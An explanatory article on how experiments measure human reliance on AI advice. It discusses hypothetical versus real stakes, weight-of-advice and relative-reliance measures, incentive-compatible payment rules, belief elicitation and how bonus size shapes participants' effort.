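# Hypothetical and real stakes in experiments on reliance on AI

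## What reliance experiments measure and what participants stand to lose

Reliance on AI describes whether a person follows an AI system's advice, moves towards it, hands the decision over to the system, or ignores the advice. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study reliance in experiments, often online, with paid volunteers who judge photographs, hotel reviews or short case descriptions. Other people then cite the results in arguments about doctors, investors and the staff who supervise AI systems. A doctor who follows bad advice can lose a patient or a licence, while a volunteer usually loses a few cents at most. Experimenters choose what participants stand to lose, so they partly control how much this difference matters.

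### One study from recruitment to payment

Bogert, Schecter and Watson's *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (2021) is a fairly typical study. The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small sums. The first of their three experiments drew 611 responses, and 530 people remained after the researchers removed duplicate internet addresses, failed attention checks and a few other cases. Each participant looked at ten photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000 people, guessed the number in each and rated their confidence in the guess. They then saw advice and guessed again. Half read that the advice came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images", and half read that it was the average guess of 5,000 other people. Both groups saw the same figure, which was the true count from the image database.

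Every participant earned $1.50, and those whose final guesses were in the top fifth for accuracy earned another $0.50. Participants knew there was a bonus but not how large it was. Only the bonus depended on accuracy, and it was very small, averaging ten cents per participant, or one cent per photograph.

Because the advice was always correct, the surest way to earn the bonus was to copy it every time. But the researchers excluded 14 people who had treated the advice the same way throughout, either adopting it exactly or ignoring it completely. The analysis therefore left out anyone who had consistently used the best-paying strategy.

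People moved further towards the advice when it was labelled "algorithm", and the label made more difference on harder pictures. Bogert and colleagues mentioned medical diagnosis, bail decisions and stock picking, and warned decision-makers that they probably rely on algorithms for difficult problems. That may well be true, but participants had only about a cent at stake on each answer, and the design doesn't test whether a judge at a bail hearing would do the same.

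### Reliance and how to measure it

Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to someone else, and reliance as acting on their advice. People can rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank's adviser but still decides that the advice is the best option available. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 180 people who used an AI assistant for everyday choices such as picking an apartment. When the assistant asked clarifying questions first, people accepted more of its answers unchanged, including answers with a planted mistake. Their general trust in it stayed the same, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the change.

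The crowd-counting study used the judge-advisor design. The participant (the judge) answers alone, sees advice, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists developed this procedure in the 1990s to study advice between people, and it is now close to standard in studies of reliance on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this sequence.

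In the judge-advisor design, the first answer is meant to show what the person would have done without help. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) did not collect a first answer in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Their participants saw the AI's prediction together with the case, and they measured reliance as the share of cases in which the participant's choice matched the prediction. A match can mean that the AI persuaded the participant, or that the participant would have chosen the same answer anyway. However, the judge-advisor design makes everyone work through the case before seeing the AI's prediction. A busy professional can skip that step, and higher stakes might discourage them from doing so. The design may therefore hide part of the effect of stakes.

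When answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first answer to advice that the final answer covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a participant first guesses 100, sees advice of 150 and settles on 120, the weight is 20/50, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway to it, and 1 means they adopted it.

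The formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. For example, someone who guesses 148, sees advice of 150 and ends at 158 scores 5. Bogert and colleagues used the absolute values of the numerator and denominator, which discards the direction of the move. A participant who moves from 100 to 80 after advice of 150 therefore scores 0.4 instead of −0.4.

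Measured reliance also depends on the averaging method. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts for an imaginary city with advice from a municipal AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers dropped cases with a very small gap between the initial forecast and the advice, and cut the ratios off at 0 and 1. The average weights of advice were then 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, in that order. When they instead fitted a single weight to all the forecasts pooled together, the weights were 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, which moved the municipal AI from last place to first. The margins of error on the pooled weights overlap heavily, so that ranking is uncertain.

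A weight of 0.4 is too low if the advice was right and too high if it was badly wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. To detect both, the experimenter has to know which advice was correct and include some that was wrong.

For yes-or-no tasks Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that take this into account:

- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the participant ends up right.
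- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the participant stays right.

A participant who starts out wrong on eight cases where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer on three of them, has a relative AI reliance of 3/8, or 0.375. If the same participant starts out right on four cases where the AI is wrong, and keeps their answer on three, their relative self-reliance is 3/4, or 0.75. Cases where the participant's first answer matches the AI's advice don't count towards either figure, because they can't show whether the participant relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

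Describing a person's reliance takes both numbers. Someone who always copies the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never listens to it scores the reverse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) makes the same point about users who strongly resist AI, who avoid misleading advice but also miss useful corrections.

In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict corrected 30% of their wrong first answers when the advice was right, and kept 72% of their right ones when it was wrong. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised the first figure to 39%, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and barely changed the second. A single accuracy score would not have shown these effects separately. Raees and Papangelis found that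 ten of their 22 studies used this newer pair of measures, while another ten judged only whether the final decision followed good advice and rejected bad advice. The older scoring also counts people as overreliant when they were wrong from the start and the AI merely agreed with them, so "overreliance" can mean different things in different papers.

### What a wrong answer costs

Stakes are what the decision-maker, or someone else, gains or loses depending on whether the decision is right. In *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, Fitzgerald (2024) calls stakes real when choices lead to actual payoffs or consequences, and hypothetical when they do not. A flat fee is real money, but it creates no stakes because participants receive it whatever they decide. Marusich and colleagues, for example, paid participants a flat $5.00 for a session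 that most finished within 20 minutes.

Many studies fall in between, with token stakes. They pay for accuracy, but too little to justify the effort of avoiding a mistake. Schemmer and colleagues paid €5.83 for taking part and 12 cents for each correct decision. If rereading a review for another minute raised a participant's chance of being right by ten percentage points, the expected reward for that minute would be 1.2 cents. The bonus gives participants hardly any reason to reread, though some will do so out of pride or interest.

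The experiment by Zheng and colleagues is a borderline case. They paid participants £3 and told them that careful answers would earn a further £0.20, but paid the £0.20 to everyone who finished and passed the attention checks. Participants therefore believed that a token amount depended on their answers, although accepting a faulty answer did not reduce their pay. The stakes they believed in are the better guide to the result, because beliefs shape behaviour during the task, but a careful report would also give the actual stakes.

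Stakes are consequential when a wrong decision makes the decision-maker actually lose something they care about. The sum of money needed depends on how hard the task is and who is doing it. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, complained that the stakes in earlier experiments had "little tangible effect" on participants. They paid 50 cents for each correct verdict on a hotel review, and in one condition also deducted 80 cents for each wrong one, so a correct verdict left a participant $1.30 better off than a wrong one.

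The maximum bonus can overstate how much is at stake in each decision. Participants in the experiment behind *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) could win a bonus of $6, equal to their fee for the whole session. But the bonus depended on one decision that the researchers drew at random after 160 rounds, so each round was worth less than four cents on average. The pension study *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) more closely resembles the situation it studies. Its participants chose an investment portfolio and received between 500 and 30,000 Korean won depending on its simulated return, so a risky choice made their own pay riskier.

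### Money, other people, reputation and stories

All of these stakes are the participant's own money. That suits a question about private investors better than one about medicine, where one person decides and another suffers the consequences.

Experimenters can put the interests of someone other than the participant at risk. *A taxonomy of AI experiments* (Alekseev and Strobel, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Gogoll and Uhl in which participants gave a numerical task to either another person or an algorithm, and the result determined a third party's pay. Participants were three times as likely to choose the person, although the algorithm reproduced the performance of earlier human participants. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people entered a lottery for a real £97 prize and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won,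 after talking to ChatGPT, another person or nobody. According to the title, neither kind of advice changed what people did. There is no correct amount to donate, so a study like this can show whether advice changes people's decisions, but not whether they rely on it too much or too little.

Reputation and liability are harder to bring into an experiment. A radiologist who overrules an AI and misses a tumour may have to explain it to colleagues or a court, while an anonymous crowd worker faces nothing comparable. Haduong and Smith mention a 2023 study in which Gazit and colleagues asked managers with real responsibilities how they would behave, but did not observe their behaviour. The liability these managers faced at work was therefore only hypothetical in the survey. The city forecasts were a university course assignment with a game score, a modest stake that involved no money.

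Other experiments use described gravity, meaning serious consequences that exist only in the story. The best-known case is the online experiment by Awad and colleagues (2018), in which people decided whether a self-driving car with a fault should kill its passengers or the pedestrians in front of it. Nobody could run this experiment with real cars. Alekseev and Strobel consider some ways to give the choices real consequences. One is to promise to use the choices in programming future cars, which they think would be legally and ethically unclear. Another is to let the choices decide the fate of laboratory mice, but they note that mice lack many characteristics of the human victims in the dilemmas.

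However serious a scenario is described as being, the real stakes for participants can be at any level, which makes it easy to misread a study. Some of the city forecasts concerned public health, but participants could lose only points in a game. When a paper calls its task "high-stakes", it helps to check whether the phrase describes the scenario or what participants could lose.

### Why economists pay

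Experimental economists decided early on that choices in an experiment should have real consequences. In the 1930s and 1940s, some researchers tried to map people's preferences by asking them to choose between imaginary bundles of goods. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman objected in 1942 that such answers are poor evidence of what people would choose if they had to live with the result. Fitzgerald credits this critique with a key role in persuading leading experimenters to pay participants, and by the end of the 1950s most of them did.

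Vernon Smith later argued, in his theory of induced value (1976), that experimenters can set what each outcome is worth to participants by paying them according to a known schedule, whatever their private tastes, as long as they prefer more money to less. In 1982 he added conditions, two of which are closely relevant to reliance experiments. The reward has to depend on what the participant does, and differences in reward have to outweigh the other things the participant cares about, such as effort and boredom. A flat fee fails the first condition, while a bonus of 12 cents meets it but quite possibly fails the second.

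Fitzgerald finds two main reasons in this literature for paying participants. Hypothetical stakes may shift the average answer, and they may make answers noisier because people take less care. Economists also avoid deceiving participants, which helps because a promised bonus motivates only people who believe it will be paid.

Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers often did without such payments because a written scenario costs little, reaches thousands of people and can describe situations that no laboratory could stage. Many of their questions are also about perceptions, which have no correct answer to reward. Economists have recently loosened their rule, with leading journals publishing more hypothetical-stakes work, but there is a dispute over whether hypothetical choices are good enough.

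### Which claims need real stakes

Some claims about reliance can be tested without real stakes. An experiment in which almost nothing depends on people's guesses can still show that a word on a label can shift those guesses. It is weaker evidence for a claim about how much people do something, such as that they correct 30% of their errors with AI help, because anything that makes people try harder, including real stakes, could change the figure.

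Claims about treatment effects, the changes that an experimenter causes by adding something like an explanation, are less straightforward. Fitzgerald argues that stakes matter for these claims only if the effect differs between real and hypothetical conditions. Within one experiment, it can differ for some outcomes and not others. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment that varied both AI advice and stakes. Without stakes, access to the advice lowered the share of correct answers by 17.6 percentage points. Adding stakes changed that effect by only 1.5 points, which is well within chance, although the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about seven points. The advice raised confidence by 46 points without stakes and by 36 with them. A purely hypothetical version of the experiment would therefore have been roughly right about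 accuracy but overstated the effect on confidence by nearly 30%.

If a study is meant to support claims about a profession, its stakes should also resemble the ones that profession faces. A larger bonus makes the stakes more like a private investor's, but it does much less for a study about doctors, who mostly risk other people's health and their own standing. Anyone designing or judging an experiment on reliance therefore has to ask which claim it is meant to support, whether people with something to lose would have behaved differently, and what they would need to have at stake.

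## Writing a payment rule that rewards good use of the advice

A payment rule sets how much a participant earns for each possible answer. Researchers who study AI advice have often chosen one without much explanation. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published up to November 2023, in which crowd workers acted as the decision-makers. Of these, 88 gave some description of pay. The paper lists 47 studies with a base fee and a bonus, 41 with only a base fee and 5 with only a bonus, which adds up to 93, not 88. Its overall totals (83 studies with a base fee, 52 with a bonus) imply 36 with only a base fee, so the 41 is probably an error. With either figure, at least four in ten of the studies that described their pay offered nothing extra for a good decision.

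Most of the bonuses depended on accuracy, but the payment rules varied widely. One study paid 5 cents for each correctly labelled review, and another paid $5 to anyone who got more than 65% right. A third added 5 cents for a right answer and took away 2 cents for a wrong one, while a fourth gave large bonuses to the two people who earned the most virtual money. Researchers rarely said how they chose the amounts, and only five papers discussed how the scheme was explained to participants.

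Kaur and colleagues propose a five-step procedure. First, the researcher writes down what the payment is for, including the behaviour it should encourage. Second, the researcher sets a base fee, which should reflect the minimum wage, the platform's recommended rate, the difficulty of the task and the results of a pilot. Third, the researcher designs the bonus by deciding the total amount, whether it depends on performance, completion or luck, how to measure performance, and how to turn that measure into money. Fourth, after the task, the researcher asks participants whether the pay seemed fair and motivated them. Finally, the researcher considers how the scheme may have affected the results.

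They tried the procedure on an existing study of trip planning, which had paid £8 an hour plus 20p for each accurate answer. They considered paying more for correct answers when the AI was wrong, to discourage blind copying. They rejected this because the study was meant to measure appropriate reliance, and the bonus would have paid people to display it.

A second reason to avoid such a bonus is that it can reward participants for giving an answer they think is wrong. Suppose a correct answer to a yes-or-no question pays 10 cents when the AI is right and 50 cents when the AI is wrong. A participant who thinks the AI has an 80% chance of being right expects to earn 8 cents on average by following it and 10 cents by choosing the opposite answer.

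### Paying for answers and estimates

The five steps don't specify which formula to use. Economists look for an incentive-compatible rule, under which participants earn the most on average by reporting or choosing what they believe is best.

The simplest example is a fixed payment for each correct answer. If a participant thinks a hotel review is 70% likely to be fake and a correct answer pays 10 cents, answering "fake" earns 7 cents on average and answering "genuine" earns 3. Participants do best by giving the answer they think is more likely, which means taking the AI's answer whenever they think it is more likely to be right than their own.

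The obvious way to extend the payment rule to confidence encourages participants to overstate it. Suppose the experimenter pays 10 cents multiplied by the probability that the participant gave to the correct answer. On average, someone who is 70% sure and says so earns 5.8 cents, but they would earn 7 cents by claiming to be certain. A researcher who used this rule would find a lot of overconfidence, some of it caused by the payment.

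A common choice for numerical estimates is a quadratic penalty, which grows with the square of the error. Suppose a participant counts 100 people in a photograph and then sees an AI estimate of 200. They think there is a 60% chance that their own count is right and a 40% chance that the AI's is. The bonus starts at $1 and falls by one cent for every 100 units of squared error. If they stay at 100, they lose nothing if their count is right and the whole dollar if the AI's is, an average loss of 40 cents. If they move to 140, they lose 16 cents if their count is right and 36 cents if the AI's is, an average of 24 cents. No other answer has a lower average loss, because 140 is the mean of their beliefs, and reporting the mean minimizes the expected quadratic penalty.

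The economist Paul J. Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a web page of ready-made payment schemes, recommends a simpler rule, which pays participants $10 if their guess falls within a set distance of the truth. If that distance is small, the participant in the example should stay at 100, the answer most likely to win the $10. Their weight of advice is therefore 0.4 under the first rule and 0 under the second, although their beliefs about the AI are the same. Two studies can report different weights of advice because they paid for accuracy differently, so it makes sense to compare their payment rules before looking for a psychological explanation. The quadratic penalty suits a study of how people combine two estimates, but Healy's rule is much easier to explain.

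### Paying for honest probabilities

Researchers may also want to know how likely participants think the AI is to be right, and a quadratic rule can reward honest answers here too. If a participant reports a probability q that the AI is right, they receive $8 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if it is right and $8 × (1 − q²) if it is wrong. Someone who believes 80% and says so gets $7.68 or $2.88, which averages $6.72. If they say 50%, they get $6 whatever happens. A cautious person may well prefer the certain $6, and the researcher would then wrongly record that they had no idea whether to trust the AI. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, considers this a reason to give up the quadratic rule and let participants choose from a menu of bets.

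Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, kept the quadratic formula but used it to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the participant wins if their squared error is smaller than that number. Since there are only two outcomes, disliking financial risk no longer gives participants a reason to misreport their beliefs. The table applies the rule to a participant who believes the AI has an 80% chance of being right.

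| Reported chance that the AI is right | Chance of the prize if it is right | Chance of the prize if it is wrong | Overall chance for this participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The honest report of 80% gives the best overall chance of a prize. Reporting 70% instead lowers that chance by only one percentage point, and it raises the chance of a prize in the unlucky case by 15 points.

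Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report honestly under this rule. They told students the probability that a computer would pick a red urn over a blue one, then asked them to report the chance of red. The correct answer was the number they had just read, and the prize was $8. When the screen showed the chance of winning for each possible answer, 41.5% of reports were false. Another group was told only that an honest report would give them the best chance of winning, and 21.7% of their reports were false.

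The students who saw the numbers tended to shift their answers towards 50%. One wrote afterwards that a 75% chance either way seemed the best way to make money. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed this bias, but 32.5% of reports were still false. A later *Replication Report* confirmed the bias towards 50% using the original data.

This bias can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Men were more overconfident than women without the numbers on screen, as in the original, but the difference disappeared when the numbers were shown. The same could happen in a study comparing how much experts and novices trust an AI, since answers bunched around 50% would make the two groups look alike.

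The rule doesn't seem to do better online, where most reliance experiments take place. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared it with asking people for a probability without paying for accuracy. The binarized rule took participants longer and led to larger errors, even among those who were good with numbers. If confidence is a secondary measure, a plain question is a reasonable choice. A researcher who wants to pay for confidence reports can tell participants that honesty gives them the best chance of the prize and offer the formula on request. Danz and colleagues did this with 60 students, and one of them asked to see it.

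### Putting a price on access to the AI

Another way to measure reliance is to find out what people would pay for the AI's help. Asking them directly gives them no reason to answer accurately, but the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, published in 1964, gives them one. The participant receives some money, say 50 cents, and states the most they would pay for the AI. A computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the participant pays the drawn price and gets the AI. Otherwise they keep the money and work alone.

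Suppose the AI is worth 30 cents to someone. If they state 40, they may have to buy it for 35 and lose 5 cents. If they state 20, they may miss the chance to buy it for 25 and gain 5 cents. Stating 30 avoids both problems.

The AI's monetary value to participants depends on the accuracy bonus. If they earn 10 cents per correct answer over 20 cases, and the AI would raise their accuracy from 60% to 75%, it would earn them an extra 30 cents. Someone who offers 45 cents for the AI's help may overrate the AI, or may be paying the other 15 cents to avoid the work. The experimenter can't tell which from the offer alone, and so should also ask how accurate the participant expects the AI to be.

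Many people find the procedure confusing. Burfurd and Wilkening (2025), in *Experimental guidance for eliciting beliefs with the Stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism*, studied a version for probabilities. When they left out the comprehension quiz, answers became much less accurate and far more of them were at the ends of the scale. Healy recommends a list of choices instead. In each row, the participant chooses between the AI and a sum of money that rises from row to row. The computer picks one row and carries out the participant's choice. The row where the participant switches from the AI to the money shows roughly what the AI is worth to them.

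### Penalties and the option not to answer

Some experiments let participants say "I don't know", as a doctor might refer a patient to a colleague. The payment rule then has to make it sensible to abstain when they are unsure enough. Suppose a right answer earns γ, a wrong answer costs β and abstaining pays nothing. A participant whose chance of being right is p earns, on average:

pγ − (1 − p)β

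If they care only about average earnings (economists call this being risk-neutral), they should answer when this is above zero, which means when

p > β / (γ + β)

With a reward of 10 cents for a right answer and a penalty of 30 for a wrong one, participants should answer only if they are more than 75% sure. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so guessing is always better than abstaining. If participants then copy doubtful AI advice instead of abstaining, the researcher can't conclude that the AI made them overconfident, because copying paid better. The scheme that pays 5 cents for a right answer and deducts 2 for a wrong one has a threshold of 29%. With that scheme, an option to abstain would be useless on yes-or-no questions, because the likelier answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

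Experimenters who don't want to take money from participants can pay them for abstaining. If abstaining pays s, the threshold becomes (β + s) / (γ + β). With a reward of 10 cents, no penalty and 6 cents for abstaining, the threshold is 60%. Cautious people will still abstain when their chances are somewhat above any of these thresholds, so a few extra abstentions don't show that they misjudged their chances.

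If participants have to answer, a penalty raises the stakes without changing which answer is best. On a yes-or-no question, the likelier answer earns (2p − 1)(γ + β) more on average than the other one, which is positive whenever p is above one half. Haduong and Smith's 50-cent reward gives someone who is 70% sure an average advantage of 20 cents from choosing the likelier answer, and their 80-cent penalty raises that to 52 cents. A penalty may have a further effect on people who mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining it, and Kaur and colleagues warn that large penalties could put people off taking part.

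This holds only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. When one kind is worse, as a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, the less likely answer can be the better choice.

### When reliance counts as a mistake

Researchers often conclude that participants relied on an AI too much or too little. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that most of these researchers can't justify that conclusion. To call a decision flawed, a researcher has to show that the participant could have worked out a better one from the information the experiment provided. Even a perfectly rational participant could do that only if they knew how the experimenter scores each answer and how the AI's output relates to the truth.

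Their example is an experiment in which people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking a punctual flight earns 50 cents and booking a delayed one costs $1. Turning down a punctual flight costs 50 cents and turning down a delayed one earns 80 cents. With these payoffs, a participant should book only if the chance of delay is below about 36%. Suppose the AI predicts that a flight will be on time, with a 40% chance that it won't. Booking loses 10 cents on average and refusing gains 2 cents, so the participant should refuse. If the flight then leaves on time, a researcher who judges reliance by whether the AI's prediction was correct will record the refusal as underreliance. A participant who never saw the payoffs cannot know which choice the researcher considers right.

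Telling participants how accurate the AI is may not be enough either. Imagine an AI that correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, its delay warnings are right 80% of the time. If one flight in ten is delayed, out of 100 flights it correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags 18, so its warnings are right only 31% of the time. A participant who knows the 80% figure but not how common delays are can't tell whether to believe a warning.

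The usual measures of reliance count following wrong advice as overreliance, even when following it was the best decision at the time. If an AI is right 80% of the time and participants can't tell which answers are wrong, their best strategy is always to follow it, and every error they make will then count as overreliance. Hullman and colleagues recommend comparing participants with the best result anyone could have achieved with the same information. That result is 80% in this example, so someone who scores 74% should be judged as 6 points below it rather than 26 points below a perfect score.

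A review examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Its standard applied to the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Ten of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information to meet that standard, seven in every condition and three in only some. Another four papers were too vague to judge. At least 14 of the 39 paid a flat fee, and 25 judged participants' answers by a different rule from the one that determined their pay. These studies are several years old, so practice may have improved.

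Hullman and colleagues defend giving participants a scoring rule, although an experiment without one might seem more realistic, since nobody tells a real traveller what a delay is worth. They argue that without a rule, participants have to guess what the researcher wants, and their guesses needn't resemble the goals they have when they book a real flight. This seems right for any claim that people decided badly, but it doesn't rule out simpler claims. If participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the AI, and those with it get more answers right, the AI caused the improvement, whether or not anyone stated a scoring rule.

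Participants need only enough information to identify the best response, so this advice doesn't conflict with the urn experiment, in which people reported less honestly once they saw exactly how the payment worked. For a choice, "10 cents if you are right, minus 30 if you are wrong" is short and clear. For a probability, participants can learn that honest answers pay best without seeing a formula. Hullman and colleagues accept that a rule can be incentive-compatible in theory and still confuse people.

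### Hedging and tournaments

Payment rules that work for a single answer can fail when an experimenter combines them. Suppose a judge-advisor experiment pays 10 cents for a correct first answer and another 10 cents for a correct final answer. A participant first judges a review to be genuine, then sees the AI call it fake, and still thinks there is a 60% chance that it's genuine. If they keep their answer, they have a 60% chance of earning 20 cents and otherwise earn nothing, for an average of 12 cents. If they switch, exactly one of their two answers must be right, so they are certain to earn 10 cents. A cautious participant may switch to get the certain payment, and the researcher would record reliance on advice that the participant didn't believe.

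The usual solution is to pick one of the two answers at random and pay 20 cents if it is correct. Keeping the original answer then gives a 60% chance of winning and switching gives 50%, so switching no longer reduces the participant's risk. Experimenters often also pick one trial at random at the end and pay only for that trial. For a given budget, this doesn't change the average value of each decision, but it makes pay depend heavily on luck, which Kaur and colleagues think may discourage people who perform well.

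Paying for every trial is usually fine when there are many unrelated cases worth a few cents each. It is riskier when participants doubt that the AI is any good, because they can guarantee a middling result by following it on half the cases. Cox and Sadiraj (2019), in *Incentives*, a handbook chapter on experimental methods, complain that researchers often overlook how the payment method can distort choices.

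Tournaments create a bigger problem, because they reward people for finishing ahead of others. Suppose 50 participants all know that an AI will be right on eight of ten yes-or-no questions, but not which eight. If they all copy it, they tie at eight, and each has a 2% chance of winning a prize drawn among them. If one participant overrides the AI on a single question while the rest copy it, that participant has a 20% chance of correcting an error and winning outright with nine. Their expected score falls from 8 to 7.4, but their chance of winning the prize is ten times higher. Participants who reject good advice in such an experiment may therefore be responding sensibly to the prize.

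Bonuses for passing a threshold distort behaviour in a similar way. If participants need 14 correct answers out of 20 and can see their score, those who already have 14 or have no hope of reaching it have no financial reason to try on the remaining questions. Paying a fixed amount per correct answer avoids these problems and is easy to understand, so it is a good default when the main question is how accurately people decide.

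### Motives that money can displace

Even a well-designed payment rule can change the behaviour the experimenter wants to study. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, objects that economists treat payment as if it were participants' only motive. People also have motives such as curiosity, pride or a sense of fairness, and money can interact with these in unexpected ways. In an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), participants paid a small amount for solving IQ questions did worse than those paid nothing. Gneezy suggests that a low payment may signal that a task is unimportant, or turn a favour into a poor business deal.

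A bonus for accuracy suits a study of how accurate people can be with an AI's help, but it works against the motive under study when the question is whether people dislike letting a machine make a decision. Suppose an algorithm is ten percentage points more accurate than a human adviser and each correct decision pays $1. Choosing the algorithm is then worth an extra 10 cents on average. Participants who would give up only 5 cents to avoid the machine will choose it anyway, and the experiment will miss their dislike. Those who still choose the human give up 10 cents on average, which is some evidence of how strong their dislike is. To detect weaker dislike, the experimenter could vary the bonus or include a group with no accuracy bonus.

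Gneezy thinks payment should remain the standard for the main behaviour in economics experiments, but that unpaid questions are often good enough for secondary measures such as beliefs and attitudes to risk. In a typical reliance study, that would mean paying participants based on their final decisions and asking them, without payment, how confident they were and how much they trusted the AI.

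## Setting the size of the payment

A well-designed payment rule still creates only token stakes if the payment doesn't make up for the effort of finding the right answer. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the trade-off between pay and effort that experimenters can also use to judge whether a bonus is large enough.

### A rational reason to accept worse advice

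In their model, a participant sees the AI's answer and either accepts it or solves the case alone. A right answer earns γ and a wrong one costs β. Solving the case takes effort, and λ is the value of that effort in money. The AI is right with probability P_AI, and the participant, if they do the work, is right with probability P_H. The average earnings are:

accepting: P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI)β

solving alone: P_H γ − (1 − P_H)β − λ

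Accepting is at least as good as solving when the first amount is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If the work took no effort, participants would accept the AI's answer only when the AI was at least as accurate as they were. The last term lowers the accuracy they require of the AI, most of all when the work is hard and the stakes are small.

Suppose a right answer pays 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving a case takes effort worth 2p. Someone who would be right 90% of the time earns 5.4p on average by solving, or 3.4p after subtracting the effort. Accepting the answer of an AI that is right only 60% of the time earns 3.6p on average, so they do better by accepting. The table shows how accurate the AI must be for this person to do better by accepting at different stakes.

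| Difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer | Least accurate AI worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 6p | 57% |
| 12p | 73% |
| 20p | 80% |
| £1 | 88% |
| £6 | 89.7% |

At 6p, this participant will follow a lot of wrong advice that they could have corrected, because they have decided that the work isn't worth 2p. They could do this without trusting the AI too much, even if they knew both probabilities exactly. A researcher who sees only their answers might mistakenly blame a cognitive bias.

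Under the model, larger payments should discourage only the reliance that comes from saving effort. If the AI is more accurate than the participant, accepting its advice is the better choice at any stakes, so higher stakes won't necessarily reduce reliance overall.

Real participants also care about things the model leaves out. If being right gives someone as much satisfaction as another 6p would, their cut-off rises from 57% to 73%. Many people will check the AI's answer instead of starting from scratch, and for them λ represents the effort of checking. Researchers who want to study whether people rely on AI to save effort should show the advice from the start, because the judge-advisor design makes participants do the work first.

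When participants have a limited time to complete as many cases as they can, doubling the pay for every case gives them no new reason to slow down. Spending 20 seconds on one case costs them the money they could have earned on others, and doubling the pay doubles both that cost and what they can earn on the case.

### Why errors in estimates are so cheap

Small stakes are an even bigger problem when participants give numerical estimates. Suppose a participant first guesses 100 and the AI advises 150. Given what the participant knows, the best final answer is 135, a weight of advice of 0.7, but they answer 120, a weight of 0.4. Being 15 units from the best answer adds 225 to their average squared error. If the quadratic penalty deducts £0.0001 per squared unit, the mistake costs them about 2p.

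The general formula is:

average loss = penalty rate × (best weight − weight used)² × (distance from first answer to advice)²

Because of the squares, the loss shrinks quickly as the advice gets closer. If the advice were only 25 units away, the same error in weight would cost about half a penny. Economists call this the flat-payoff problem, since earnings barely change over a wide range of answers around the best one. On a graph, a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.7 looks like serious underreliance, but the participant has almost no financial reason to avoid it.

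Raising the penalty rate is expensive because the experimenter would have to raise the bonus as well. At ten times the rate, the mistake would cost 22p, but an error of 32 units would use up a £1 bonus, and participants would have nothing more to lose from larger errors.

Harrison (1989) raised this problem about auction experiments in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*. Other economists had measured how far people's bids were from the bids that theory predicted. Harrison argued that it was more natural to measure how much expected money people gave up by bidding differently, and concluded that, by this measure, the evidence was too weak to reject the theory. In a comment on the paper, Cox, Smith and Walker rejected this way of testing behaviour and complained that Harrison had reconsidered only a small part of the evidence.

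A study of reliance can report both how far participants' weight on the AI's advice was from the best weight and how much money that error cost them. Small losses are a good explanation for answers that scatter widely around the best weight. They are a weaker explanation when nearly everyone moves too little toward the advice, because moving too far would cost just as little.

### Paying people to solve cases alone

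Holstein and colleagues proposed to offset the effort with an extra bonus, θ, for participants who choose to solve a case alone and get it right. The condition for accepting becomes:

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β)

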